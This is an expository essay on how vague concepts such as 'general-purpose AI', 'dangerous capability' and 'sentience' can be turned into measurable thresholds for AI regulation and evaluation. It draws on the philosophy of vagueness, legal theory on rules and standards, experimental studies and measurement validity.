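# Turning fuzzy concepts into working thresholds in AI evaluation and regulation

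## Vague, family-resemblance and open-textured concepts, and what a threshold adds

Legislators, regulators and AI companies attach duties to imprecise terms. A developer has extra duties if its model counts as "general-purpose AI" or has a "dangerous capability", and many people think that a "sentient" machine would have moral claims on its makers. None of these terms has an agreed boundary. To apply one to a particular system, an official needs a quantity to measure, a value at which the answer changes, and a statement of what follows from the answer. Doctors have set such thresholds for obesity, and legislators have set them for adulthood. Philosophers of language have worked out why this is hard to do for such terms. Their distinctions matter in practice because different kinds of imprecision need different solutions, and one kind has no lasting solution.

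### Borderline cases and the heap

A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A man 1.8 metres in height, for example, is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. A borderline case is relative if the doubt comes only from the method used to check. *Vagueness*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She divides his weight in kilograms by the square of his height in metres and checks whether the result exceeds 30. This method has doubtful cases too, so she can turn to a weight-for-height chart, but the chart ignores muscle and heavy bones. In an absolute borderline case, no inquiry could settle the question, because the way people use the word leaves it open.

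An inconclusive test of an AI model could mean that the question has no definite answer or that the evaluator hasn't found it yet. It is easy to guess wrong, and an evaluator who decides too early that there is no answer stops looking for one. A snake's tail, for example, begins where its rib cage ends, even though "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" sounds like a question without an answer.

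Vagueness troubles anyone who draws lines because of the sorites paradox (from the Greek *soros*, heap), which historians usually credit to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and one more grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains do not make a heap. The same argument runs on training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, that a developer spends on training a model. Write S(n) for "a training run of n operations is small":

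```
S(1)
For every n: if S(n), then S(n + 1)
Therefore S(10^26)
```

Anyone who has paid for a run of 10^26 operations would reject the conclusion, yet the middle premise looks safe because one multiplication more or less never seems to matter. The argument also works with larger steps. Going from 10^20 to 10^26 in steps of one per cent takes about 1,390 steps, few enough to write out, and it would be hard to defend treating two developers differently over a one per cent difference in compute.

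Anyone who denies the middle premise must accept an exact cutoff, because if S is true of 1 and false of 10^26, ordinary logic implies that some run is small while a run one operation longer is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), competent speakers apparently both must and must not draw a line. The entry also lists three conditions for the argument: neighbouring values differ only slightly, the word is true of the first value and false of the last, and the values are ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies. The last condition is easy to overlook with AI, where compute decides whether a training run is small but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. Anyone who argues about danger by counting operations is therefore using a proxy for it.

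A grey zone between clear cases gives a rule two edges to defend instead of one. Suppose runs below 10^23 operations count as small, runs above 10^25 count as large, and officials review the rest one by one. Each edge is open to the same argument as a single threshold, just as people are no surer when twilight begins than when night does. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Some think it is an illusion, and point out that ordinary speakers never talk of "borderline borderline cases". Its defenders reply that people avoid the phrase because it is confusing, though still meaningful. The dispute matters little to a rule-maker, because a review zone may be a good idea but its edges must be stipulated either way.

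### Which features, and how many

The compute example has a single dimension, so the only vagueness is about how much is enough, which is vagueness of degree. Many words also have combinatorial vagueness, meaning that it is unclear which features count. In *Psychiatric Disorders Are Soft Natural Kinds*, Stein illustrates both with depression, where it can be unclear how much depression a diagnosis requires (degree) and what sorts of symptoms it requires (combination).

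*The good, the bad, and the ugly* takes up the philosopher William Alston's example of "religion", a word that speakers apply using several criteria. An activity that meets all of them is a religion and one that meets none is not, but many activities meet only some. Six yes-or-no criteria have 64 possible combinations, and this rule settles only two. Measuring each criterion more finely wouldn't settle the other 62, so someone has to decide which combinations qualify. The cases in between can't always be ranked, either. If two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, it may be impossible to say which is redder. Similarly, if one AI model does a hundred tasks passably and another does ten superbly, it may be impossible to say which is more "general".

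Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known description of such concepts in sections 66 to 71 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asks readers to look at board games, card games, ball games and children's ring games and see whether they all have anything in common. Similarities appear and disappear from one group to the next. He calls these "family resemblances" because they overlap as build, eye colour, gait and temperament do among members of a family. He also compares them to a thread whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres, none of which runs its whole length. He considers it playing with words to say that games do share something, namely that each has at least one property from a long list.

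Four items might have the features ABC, BCD, ACD and ABD, where each letter stands for one feature. Any two of them share two features and no feature belongs to all four, yet the rule "at least three of A, B, C and D" covers every one. Another set of items might form a chain, such as ABCD, BCDE, CDEF, DEFG and EFGH. Each item shares three features with its neighbour, but the first and last share none, and the next item may have a feature that nobody has listed. A counting rule works for the first set because its list of features is fixed, but it fails for the chain because new features can keep appearing. Words that people keep stretching to cover new technology probably behave more like the chain.

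Wittgenstein thought that one could draw a boundary around the concept of a game: "You can draw one; for none has so far been drawn." In section 69 he adds that one can do this for a special purpose, though the concept was usable without a boundary, much as people measured in paces before anyone fixed the pace at 75 centimetres. The purpose then justifies the boundary. A legislator who defines "game" to tax gambling may draw a good line for the tax without learning anything about what games are.

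Some words can be described as "broad-spectrum concepts" because they apply to an unusually wide range of kinds and degrees. People call crows, toddlers, chess programs and physicists intelligent, and they use "agency" almost as freely. The breadth of "intelligence" causes trouble because it involves many different features, each with its own degrees. Breadth alone is harmless, since "prime number" covers infinitely many cases and has no borderline ones.

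### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher in the Vienna Circle, argued in "Verifiability" (1945) that even if someone settled every existing borderline case of a concept, doubt could still arise about whether the concept applies. He was attacking the doctrine that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. He called the phenomenon the porosity of concepts, and the philosopher William Kneale gave it its English name, open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither its established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies.

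Waismann imagines checking that there is a cat next door. The creature looks like a cat and purrs when he pats it, but then it grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. It is unclear whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. He also imagines a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but emits an unknown sort of radiation. Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy gives a less fanciful example. "Mother" was not a vague word, but its users took for granted that the woman who produces the ovum also carries the child, and reproductive technology can separate the two.

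Waismann wrote, "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." Shapiro and Roberts illustrate the remedy for vagueness with an agreement to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. The agreement works because everybody knows what causes the doubts, whereas with open texture nobody knows that in advance. A definition of "AI model" written for a single trained network may fit every product on the market and still leave unclear how to classify a thousand small networks that pass work among themselves.

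Many philosophers, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, would object that words such as "gold" refer to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples, so future research, not our decisions, will settle the strange cases. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they point out that classification depends on its purpose, since a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce while a biologist groups them with oranges. They also find open texture intuitively right for artefacts such as cars and chairs. AI models are artefacts, so research looks unlikely to settle the strange cases of "general-purpose AI", though it looks more promising for "sentience".

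Waismann exempted mathematics from open texture. *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) explains that someone who has given the sides and angles of a triangle has described it completely. The number 10^26 is closed in this way, but "the operations that went into training this model" is an empirical description, and it may be unclear whether it includes abandoned trial runs. Bertrand Russell argued more generally that all language is vague, so a defined term inherits the vagueness of the words in its definition, and even "noon" is imprecise because time standards are. The philosopher Roy Sorensen finds Russell's criticism flawed. Even if Russell is right, a rule-maker can accept the remaining doubt if it is much smaller than the doubt the definition removed.

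Waismann described open texture as "something like possibility of vagueness". *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* rejects that description and also criticizes Waismann for seeming to think that only definitions draw boundaries. The second criticism has some practical importance, because officials and judges also draw boundaries, case by case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the term "open texture" into law in 1961 to describe the rules they work with.

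### What the theories of vagueness imply for a stipulated line

Imagine a regulator who declares that a training run is "large" from 10^24 operations upward. The figure is invented. What has she done?

Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold that "large" already had an exact boundary, fixed by how speakers use the word, and that vagueness is our ignorance of where it lies. A regulator's threshold is far more likely to miss that boundary than to match it, and she could never find out which it did, so an epistemicist regulator could not present 10^24 as a discovery. Williamson explains the ignorance by a margin for error, because close to the boundary even a correct verdict is correct by luck and so isn't knowledge. The theory keeps classical logic intact, since it treats the sorites argument as having a false premise. But it also requires us to believe that imprecise usage fixes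 a boundary down to the last operation, through a function that nobody could recognise even if they came across it.

Supervaluationists such as Kit Fine hold that usage permits a range of sharpenings of a vague word, or ways of making it precise, with no hidden boundary that settles which is correct. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them. "A run of 10^26 operations is large" meets that test. At 10^24 the sentence is true on some sharpenings and false on others, so it is neither true nor false, although "this run is large or it is not" is still true. On this account, the regulator has picked one of many admissible sharpenings. She could not have drawn the line at 10^12, because that would contradict clear cases. Critics complain that supervaluationists must assert that there is a last run that is not large while denying, of each particular run, that it is the last. The word "admissible"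 also has borderline cases.

Degree theorists let truth run from 0 to 1, so a regulator who sets a threshold is dividing a continuum. If the truth of "this run is small" falls evenly from 1 to 0 over the 1,390 steps described above, each step loses about 0.0007. On the standard rule for such logics, the statement "if this run is small, so is the next" falls short of full truth by exactly that amount, which is why each step of the argument seems flawless although the argument as a whole fails. Two developers just either side of the threshold differ by less than a thousandth in the truth of the description but owe entirely different duties. The theory's weak point is justifying its exact values, such as 0.32 rather than 0.33. Mark Sainsbury objected that degree theorists replace one artificial line with infinitely many, and that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it".

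None of these theories tells a regulator where to set a threshold. Even epistemicists, who believe that a vague term has a sharp boundary, deny that anyone can learn where it is, so she can set her threshold without waiting for philosophers to agree. She does have to be open about the fact that she is stipulating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness observes that no speaker can make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Listeners take him to be using the word in a special way for a special purpose, and once he admits this, he no longer has to defend eighteen as the true end of childhood. They judge his definition by its simplicity, its fruitfulness and how much settled usage it preserves, and the best definition sometimes reclassifies a few cases that used to be clear.

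When a threshold replaces a vague concept with a precise one, people may forget that the two differ. For example, it is unclear whether someone who cuts one head off a two-headed man has decapitated him. If we stipulate that "decapitate" means "remove a head", the answer is yes, but we have answered a different question that sounds the same. A company does the same thing when it announces that its model "is not dangerous" but means that the model scored below a cut-off.

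### Measure, cut-off, consequence

An operational threshold consists of a measure, a cut-off on that measure, and a stated consequence of crossing it. For a voting age, the measure is time since birth, the cut-off is eighteen years in many countries, and the consequence is the right to vote. The rule about tall men has a measure and a cut-off but no consequence. Its cut-off of 1.835 metres looks so arbitrary because nobody has said what calling a man tall is for.

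A threshold's measure, cut-off and consequence each do something different, but none of them removes open texture. A single measure removes combinatorial vagueness by stipulation, because it puts every case on one scale. Much of the original concept can get lost in the process, as when legislators define maturity by age. The cut-off removes vagueness of degree along the chosen scale. The consequence supplies the special purpose that Wittgenstein had in mind. It also gives people a way to argue about the cut-off, because they can ask what happens to those who fall on the wrong side of it.

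"General-purpose AI" is the least problematic of the AI cases. It covers models that can do a wide range of tasks, but it is unclear which tasks, how many, and how well. The category is largely administrative, so a stipulated threshold can be clumsy or unfair to developers, but there is no underlying fact about generality that would make it incorrect.

A "dangerous capability" is an ability that would let a model, or someone using it, do severe harm, for instance by helping to make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. This definition does not specify how much help counts, or to whom, when some of it is available elsewhere. Someone still has to choose a threshold, but the harm does not depend on that choice, and a threshold set in the wrong place can leave people exposed to a model that passed.

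Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is harder still. Observers can measure behaviour and physical structure in an octopus or an AI system, but they have to infer the experience. Philosophers also disagree about whether sentience has borderline cases. If it has none, every creature near a stipulated line is either sentient or not, and a rule that misclassifies one is wrong whatever the rule-maker's purpose.

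## Choosing the form of the line: rule, standard, presumption or scale

Some duties do not need a threshold. A legislator who wants AI developers to pay for safety inspections could charge a fee that rises with training compute, without defining which developers are "large". A ban on releasing a model is harder to impose without a threshold. A rule-maker therefore has to decide what consequence a classification will have, and whether that consequence can vary by degree, before choosing any wording.

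Suppose a legislature wants outside experts to test dangerous AI models before release. It could write that duty in at least five ways, illustrated below with invented figures.

| Form | How the duty might read | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-line rule | Test every model that took 10^25 operations or more to train. | Developers know in advance where they stand, and inspectors need one number. |
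| Open standard | Test any model that a careful developer would expect to be dangerous. | It covers dangers that nobody foresaw and spares harmless models. |
| Rebuttable presumption | Test every model from 10^25 operations upward, unless its developer shows that it is not dangerous. | The number settles ordinary cases, and the party with the most information can correct a mistake. |
| Tiers | Report models from 10^24 operations, test them from 10^25, and ask permission to release them from 10^26. | Several small jumps replace a large one. |
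| Sliding scale | Test every model, for longer the more operations it took. | Nobody gains or loses much over a small difference. |

A bright line is the easiest form to apply and to evade, since a developer can stop training just short of it. Under an open standard, a developer may not learn what it had to do until after the release. A presumption, which the EU's AI Act uses for models with "systemic risk", lets developers correct the mistakes that hurt them, but they have little reason to report that a model below the threshold is dangerous. To catch such models, a regulator needs a separate power to designate them. Tiers create more boundaries to dispute, and under a sliding scale every developer's exact figure matters.

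### Fixing the content before or after people act

A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow's economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes them by timing, with legislators deciding what a rule requires before anyone acts and a court or regulator deciding what a standard requires afterwards. Rules typically cost more to create, but standards tend to cost more to use because each person has to work out what the law demands and an adjudicator has to work it out again later.

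The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends on how often the question will come up. If a rule costs $1 million more to write than a standard but $20,000 less each time it is used, it pays for itself after 50 uses. Drivers use a traffic rule that many times within minutes, but a regulator of the most advanced AI models might not see 50 cases before the rule goes out of date.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out how a rule applies to their plans than under a standard whose content is decided after they act. A court can at least award compensation after a road accident, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the files. That is a reason to fix some of the law's content in advance, even if cases are rare.

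Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from whether it is a rule or a standard. A legislator can write a rule with forty exceptions, and a judge can apply a standard by looking at a single fact. The common objection that rules are crude is therefore about detail, and a fair comparison sets a rule against an equally detailed standard.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply this choice to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. They recommend that policymakers start mainly with high-level principles, such as requiring these systems to be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers comply, while governments urgently built up their own capacity. The regime would probably become more rule-based over time. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they can quickly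 become outdated and encourage box-ticking. A regulator could also choose differently for each requirement, for example by fixing a reporting deadline now and leaving the content of a safety test open.

Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind the argument. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices and can handle the uncertainty. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and can assess a company's methods better than they can prescribe them. But their assumption that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest seems to favour rules, since a company with the wrong incentives will read a loose principle to suit itself. The proposal therefore depends on close oversight, and the case for starting with principles is much weaker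 in a country whose regulator can't yet provide it. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong.

### Vehicles in the park

Even when a legislator fixes the words in advance, someone has to apply them. In 1958 H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule has a core of settled meaning, which includes ordinary cars, and a penumbra of doubtful cases such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart thought an official could apply the core without moral reasoning. Thornton argues that what Hart meant by the "open texture" of law is closer to ordinary vagueness than to Waismann's idea of open texture.

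Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. In his example, some patriots want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is plainly a vehicle, but it endangers nobody. Fuller thought the rule obviously did not cover it.

Frederick Schauer calls such mismatches over-inclusion, when a rule forbids something that does not conflict with its purpose, and under-inclusion, when it permits something that does. A householder who bans shoes to keep his floor clean shuts out a guest in brand-new shoes and admits one with muddy bare feet. Schauer still defends following the text in many cases. It takes less time and fewer resources than looking for the best answer each time, and officials who look for the best answer may make more mistakes overall because the task is harder.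 People who disagree about what is right can also rely on a clear text when making plans.

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested how people handle these conflicts. They told 272 volunteers about a restaurant owner who, after a dog ran around barking, banned dogs to stop customers being disturbed like that again. Each volunteer judged four of eight cases. Ninety per cent said that a quiet dog, easily mistaken for a teddy bear in its owner's bag, broke the rule. Only 27 per cent said the same of a robot dog, although volunteers thought it bothered customers much more. Forty-eight per cent said that a guide dog broke the rule.

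In a second study, 200 volunteers judged actions under four rules, which covered shoes in the house, vehicles in the park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. The researchers independently varied whether an action broke the rule's text and whether it defeated the rule's purpose.

| | Defeats the purpose | Does not defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the text | 93% saw a violation | 62% |
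| Does not break the text | 22% | 4% |

The volunteers therefore gave more weight to a rule's text than to its purpose. About half of them had some legal training, and this group's answers were similar (58 per cent for over-inclusion and 25 per cent for under-inclusion). Only the ban on vehicles in the park did not follow the pattern. Its test of over-inclusion was a toy car, which most volunteers seem to have thought was not a vehicle.

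The wording mattered less when it was unclear how it applied. For a third study the researchers wrote 24 borderline cases, including a driver who dictates a message to his phone under a law against sending text messages while driving. Separate groups, 175 people in all, judged whether each person had broken the rule, whether he had done what its words describe, and whether he was to blame. Verdicts on rule-breaking correlated about as strongly with judgments about the wording (0.55) as with judgments of blame (0.61). This could be because the cases were borderline, or because each person now answered only one kind of question. A fourth study gave some support to the second explanation, since moral considerations affected spontaneous judgments more than analytic ones. The volunteers came through social media, so the exact percentages may not carry over to regulators. Still, an official working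 through a form will probably keep closer to the wording than a minister who must respond to a disaster that evening.

Relying on a word's ordinary meaning may not shrink the penumbra, because the tools used to find that meaning can produce classifications that most people would reject. *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia, 2020) checked the two tools that American judges use, by asking 206 people online to classify ten things. One group said whether each was a vehicle. A second group had only a dictionary definition of "vehicle", and a third had only data on the words that appear near "vehicle" in a large collection of news texts. The second and third groups saw a made-up word, "ailac", in place of "vehicle", so that they could not fall back on what they already knew. Most people count bicycles, aeroplanes and golf carts as vehicles, but most of the group with the news data did not, and only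 half of that group counted a bus.

The dictionary came closer to ordinary judgment in that experiment, though a broad definition can include roller skates. Across Tobia's experiments, results from the two tools diverged from ordinary judgments by 20 to 35 per cent on average, and by 80 to 100 per cent for the hardest examples. Judges and law students answered much as laypeople did. Lee and Mouritsen, whose method Tobia had tested, reply in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021) that he misstates their views, but they concede that his critique shows the method needs refining. Either way, a drafter who leaves "dangerous" undefined cannot count on a dictionary to settle what the word covers.

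*Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* takes a different approach to the same park ban. Participants see two candidates at a time and, in one version, pick the better example of a vehicle. The researchers then turn these choices into scores. Participants don't have to give a yes or no on doubtful cases, but the scores only rank the candidates, so someone still has to decide how far down the ranking the ban should apply.

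### Small differences and large consequences

*Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) calls a law "smooth" if a gradual change in the facts leads to a gradual change in the legal result, and "bumpy" if a small change sometimes makes a dramatic difference and sometimes makes none. Many courts used to apply a bumpy rule that denied all compensation to accident victims who had been even slightly careless. Most jurisdictions have since moved to some form of comparative negligence. Its pure form is smooth, so a victim who was 10 per cent at fault loses 10 per cent of the award. Bumps remain common, and *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* (Eisenberg) finds criminal law full of them.

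Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, argues that this distinction is separate from the one between rules and standards. "Reasonable care" is an open standard, yet a driver who falls just short of it may owe full damages. A 20 per cent income tax is a precise rule, yet the amount owed rises gradually with income. So a rule-maker has to decide separately how precise to make the wording and whether the consequence should change gradually or all at once.

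Suppose a test scores models from 0 to 100, the scores are evenly spread, and the test reads 2 points too high. If developers must spend $1 million on safeguards for each point, nearly all of them overspend by $2 million. If instead they must spend nothing below 50 and $100 million from 50 upward, 98 per cent of them spend the right amount, while the 2 per cent with true scores between 48 and 50 overspend by $100 million. The average error is about $2 million in both cases. A sliding scale spreads the mistakes out, which helps if one huge mistake is worse than fifty small ones, but not if the safeguard works only when complete, as a lock does.

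Kolber doesn't think smooth laws are always better, either. In the United States, police with good evidence of a felony may arrest a suspect in public without a warrant. "Felony" is a poor guide to how serious a crime is, but officers can apply the distinction easily, which may justify the loss of accuracy.

He also objects to making people draw a line without knowing what follows from being on either side of it. Suppose someone had to mark where "tall" begins in a row of a hundred women without knowing, as with the cut-off of 1.835 metres, what the label is for. One person might choose the tallest 10 per cent and another the tallest 40 per cent, and neither would be wrong. American jurors are in a similar position when they decide whether a reckless killing was extreme enough to count as murder rather than manslaughter, because courts ordinarily do not tell them the sentence for each verdict.

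Experts who help to set an AI threshold could easily end up in the same position. A biologist asked at what test score a model becomes "dangerous" might reasonably give a low number if reaching it triggers a second review and a high one if it halts development, so she needs to know which will happen. One objection to telling jurors about sentences is that they might refuse to convict if they think the punishment is excessive. A simple way to avoid this problem in AI is to tell the people who choose the cut-off what the consequence is, but not the people who mark the test.

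The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Kolber points out that two families may both "ground" their children, one for a day and the other for a month, so comparing the groundings means little. If one company's "high risk" label leads to tighter computer security and another's to a cancelled release, two models with that label may differ greatly in how dangerous their makers think they are.

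### Whether an arbitrary line can be justified

Anyone who falls just on the wrong side of a threshold can complain that it is arbitrary, since an almost identical case falls on the other side. The same complaint would apply wherever the line was drawn, so the objector concludes that no exact line on a continuum is justified.

A reason for having a line need not be a reason for its exact position, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A country has good grounds for setting a minimum voting age. Infants cannot vote sensibly, and officials who judged each teenager's maturity would be slow and might favour their own party's supporters. Those grounds rule out 5 and 40 but may leave 17 and 18 about equally good, in which case the legislature can pick either. A girl of seventeen and a half can rightly say that nothing deep separates her from her older sister, but this doesn't show that the country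 should do without a line, and any other line would put somebody else in the same position.

The reply that any figure in the range will do covers stipulations but not claims of fact. Tobia considers a theory on which a use of a word falls outside its ordinary meaning if it makes up less than 5 per cent of the examples in a collection of texts, and he asks why the figure should not be 3 or 10 per cent. A defender of the theory can't give that reply, because the theory is supposed to describe how people understand the word. A line for sentience would face the same difficulty if sentience has no borderline cases.

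Even for stipulated lines, the reply weakens as the consequences of crossing the line become more severe. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), which Kolber discusses at length, a man had offered to trade an automatic weapon for cocaine. Federal law set a minimum of thirty years in prison for "using" such a weapon in a drug crime, and lower courts disagreed about whether a trade counted as use. The Supreme Court held that it did, based on the ordinary meaning of the word, and did not discuss the length of the sentence. Perhaps the law needed some boundary for "using", but that need does not justify thirty years for a man who only just crossed it. The size of the jump in punishment needs its own defence. Where nobody can give one, the remedy is to shrink the jump, because moving the line would only change who suffers from it.

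The reply that the line had to go somewhere also assumes that people agree on the range it should fall within. Suppose one expert would restrict any model that gives a novice slight help with a pathogen, and another would restrict only a model that could guide the novice from start to finish. Both think a cut-off halfway between them is wrong, so it isn't a free choice among equally good options. A fair vote might still give people a reason to accept it, but its authority would then come from the vote rather than from the need to draw a line somewhere.

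### A procedure for choosing

A rule-maker can put these considerations in order as follows.

1. Write down the consequence before the definition. If it can come in degrees and still work, use a sliding scale, or tiers where fine measurement is too expensive.
2. If it has to be all or nothing, ask the people who disagree which cut-offs they could live with. Where their ranges do not overlap, use a standard for now and have the regulator publish reasons for each decision, or put the choice to an open vote.
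3. Where the ranges overlap, estimate how many cases will arise before the rule needs rewriting. Choose a rule if there are many, or if a wrong decision is irreversible.
4. Check what the rule would wrongly catch and wrongly miss. If it catches too much and developers hold the evidence, make it a presumption that they can rebut. If it misses too much, give the regulator a power to add cases.
5. Take a case just over the line and try to defend the full consequence to the person who bears it. If that is impossible, reduce the consequence and go back to the first step.

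## Turning a word into a list of components

Once a rule-maker knows what a classification will trigger, someone has to decide what counts as evidence for it. No one can measure directly whether a machine is "general" or "dangerous", as they could measure its weight, so whoever decides needs a list of observable features and a rule for combining them.

### Four levels between a word and a score

Political scientists met this problem when they tried to compare countries by how democratic they are. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divided measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word, including conflicting meanings. The systematized concept is the explicit definition that a particular group of researchers adopts. Indicators are what those researchers observe or count, and scores are the results for each case. For democracy, one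 indicator might be whether a governing party has ever lost an election and handed over power.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply a variant of this scheme to generative AI. Suppose a company wants to know how often its language model produces text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". To systematize it, researchers might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities), adopt a published definition, and search the literature for patterns of wording that fit it, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs is an indicator, and the researchers specify how to combine the indicators, here by adding them. They then choose a measurement instrument, such as a team of annotators with written guidelines. The annotators' counts for a sample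 of the model's outputs are the scores. Adcock and Collier used "indicator" for both the variable and the procedure that measures it, whereas Wallach and colleagues put the variable in the definition and treat the instrument as a separate level.

This separation helps people see what they disagree about. The definition needs to change if a critic points out that the list omits slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", but not if an auditor finds a bug that drops one pattern from the total. People without technical training can debate the definition, though few could find the bug.

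Abstract concepts have no correct answers to check scores against, so researchers have to gather evidence that their scores are valid, meaning that they reflect the concept. They can check whether the scores agree with those from another accepted instrument, whether they differ from scores for something else (such as text that is merely hostile), and whether they predict outside events that should accompany the concept. Reliability is separate from validity and means that repeated measurements of the same case agree.

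According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from a word to a test without first spelling out what the word means. The designers of MATH, a set of competition problems, had "problem-solving abilities" in mind, while FrontierMath's designers were thinking of what AI might contribute to mathematical research. People treat a high score on either as evidence of "mathematical reasoning", although the two groups had different ideas of what that is.

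Researchers skip the definition partly because it is slow and difficult to write. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help. They specified two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, in three ways: with a single request to a language model, with several AI agents that reviewed literature and simulated a discussion among experts, and by hand from published research. One expert on each concept spent about 15 hours scoring the results from 1 to 5. All three specifications of hate-based rhetoric scored 1 for clarity. For digital empathy, the single request scored 4 for clarity, the agents 1 and the manual version 2. With only two experts, both co-authors of the paper, the study can't establish which method is best. But the low scores for the manual versions suggest that a definition can satisfy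 scholars and still be too loose for anyone else to apply.

### Improving a concept or changing the subject

A systematized concept replaces the everyday one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called such a replacement an explication, and in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he gave four criteria for a good one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most cases, though Carnap allowed considerable differences. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, which for an empirical concept means that scientists can use it to state many general laws. It should be as simple as the other three criteria permit. His example was "fish", which in one everyday sense meant any animal that lives in water. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales and seals. The new concept is less similar to the old one but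 more fruitful, because zoologists can make far more general statements about the animals it covers.

Lawmakers need a different idea of fruitfulness, since a legal category is useful to them if the things in it call for the same treatment. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applies Carnap's approach to "artificial general intelligence" and asks what conditions the concept would have to meet to do its job, rather than what the term really means.

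P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. He argued that a scientific replacement doesn't help someone puzzled by an everyday concept, just as a physiology textbook doesn't help someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, which is handy for many jobs, but that a scientist who needs very thin slices of tissue will want a microtome.

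Carnap's reply works when the replacement is better suited to what people need the word for, such as taxing gambling, but it works less well when they want an answer about the everyday concept. If someone asks whether a chatbot can suffer, and an official answers that it meets four of the seven criteria in a regulation, the question is still open unless the official can show that the criteria correspond to suffering. Anyone who offers an explication therefore needs to argue that the new concept is connected to whatever made people care about the old one.

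### Three ways to combine components

The strictest structure is a set of necessary and sufficient conditions, where something counts if and only if it meets all of them. For example, a figure is a triangle if and only if it is closed and has exactly three straight sides. This structure fails for a family-resemblance concept, whose instances have no feature in common. If a statute defined an intelligent system as one that reasons, learns, perceives and acts, a system that did three of these very well but couldn't do the fourth would not qualify.

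Under an m-of-n rule, a case qualifies if it has at least m of n listed features, so the rule can cover a group of cases with no feature common to all of them. It is easy to apply and explain, but it treats the features as interchangeable, and each has to be either present or absent.

A weighted sum gives each feature a number of points and sets a pass mark. Suppose A is worth 3 points, B is worth 2, C and D are worth 1 each, and the pass mark is 4. Then A with any other feature is enough, and so are B, C and D together. A counts for more than any other feature but isn't necessary. A weighted sum can also give partial points for a feature that is half present. But the rule-maker has to defend every weight and accept that strength in one feature can make up for the absence of another. An m-of-n rule is the special case in which every feature is worth one point.

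### Five of nine symptoms

Psychiatrists have used an m-of-n rule for decades. The DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, lists nine symptoms of major depression. Psychiatrists often call two of them core symptoms: depressed mood, and loss of interest or pleasure. The other seven are changes in weight or appetite, changes in sleep, agitation or slowed movement, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating, and thoughts of death or suicide. To be diagnosed, a patient must have at least five of the nine during the same two weeks, including at least one core symptom. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impairment, and the clinician has to rule out certain other causes.

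Leaving those further conditions aside, we can count the combinations that qualify. There are 126 ways to have exactly five of the nine symptoms, 84 ways to have six, 36 to have seven, 9 to have eight and 1 to have all nine. We then subtract the combinations with no core symptom, whose symptoms all come from the other seven.

```
At least 5 of the 9 symptoms:       126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256
At least 5, but no core symptom:    21 + 7 + 1            =  29
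Qualifying combinations:            256 - 29              = 227
```

The rule classifies all 512 possible combinations of the nine symptoms, and writing it didn't require finding an essence of depression. The patients it groups together can be very different. One might have depressed mood, weight loss, insomnia, fatigue and guilt. Another might have lost interest in everything, sleep far too much, be physically restless, struggle to concentrate and think about death. Both qualify, and the only symptom they share is a change in sleep, because the rule counts insomnia and oversleeping as the same symptom.

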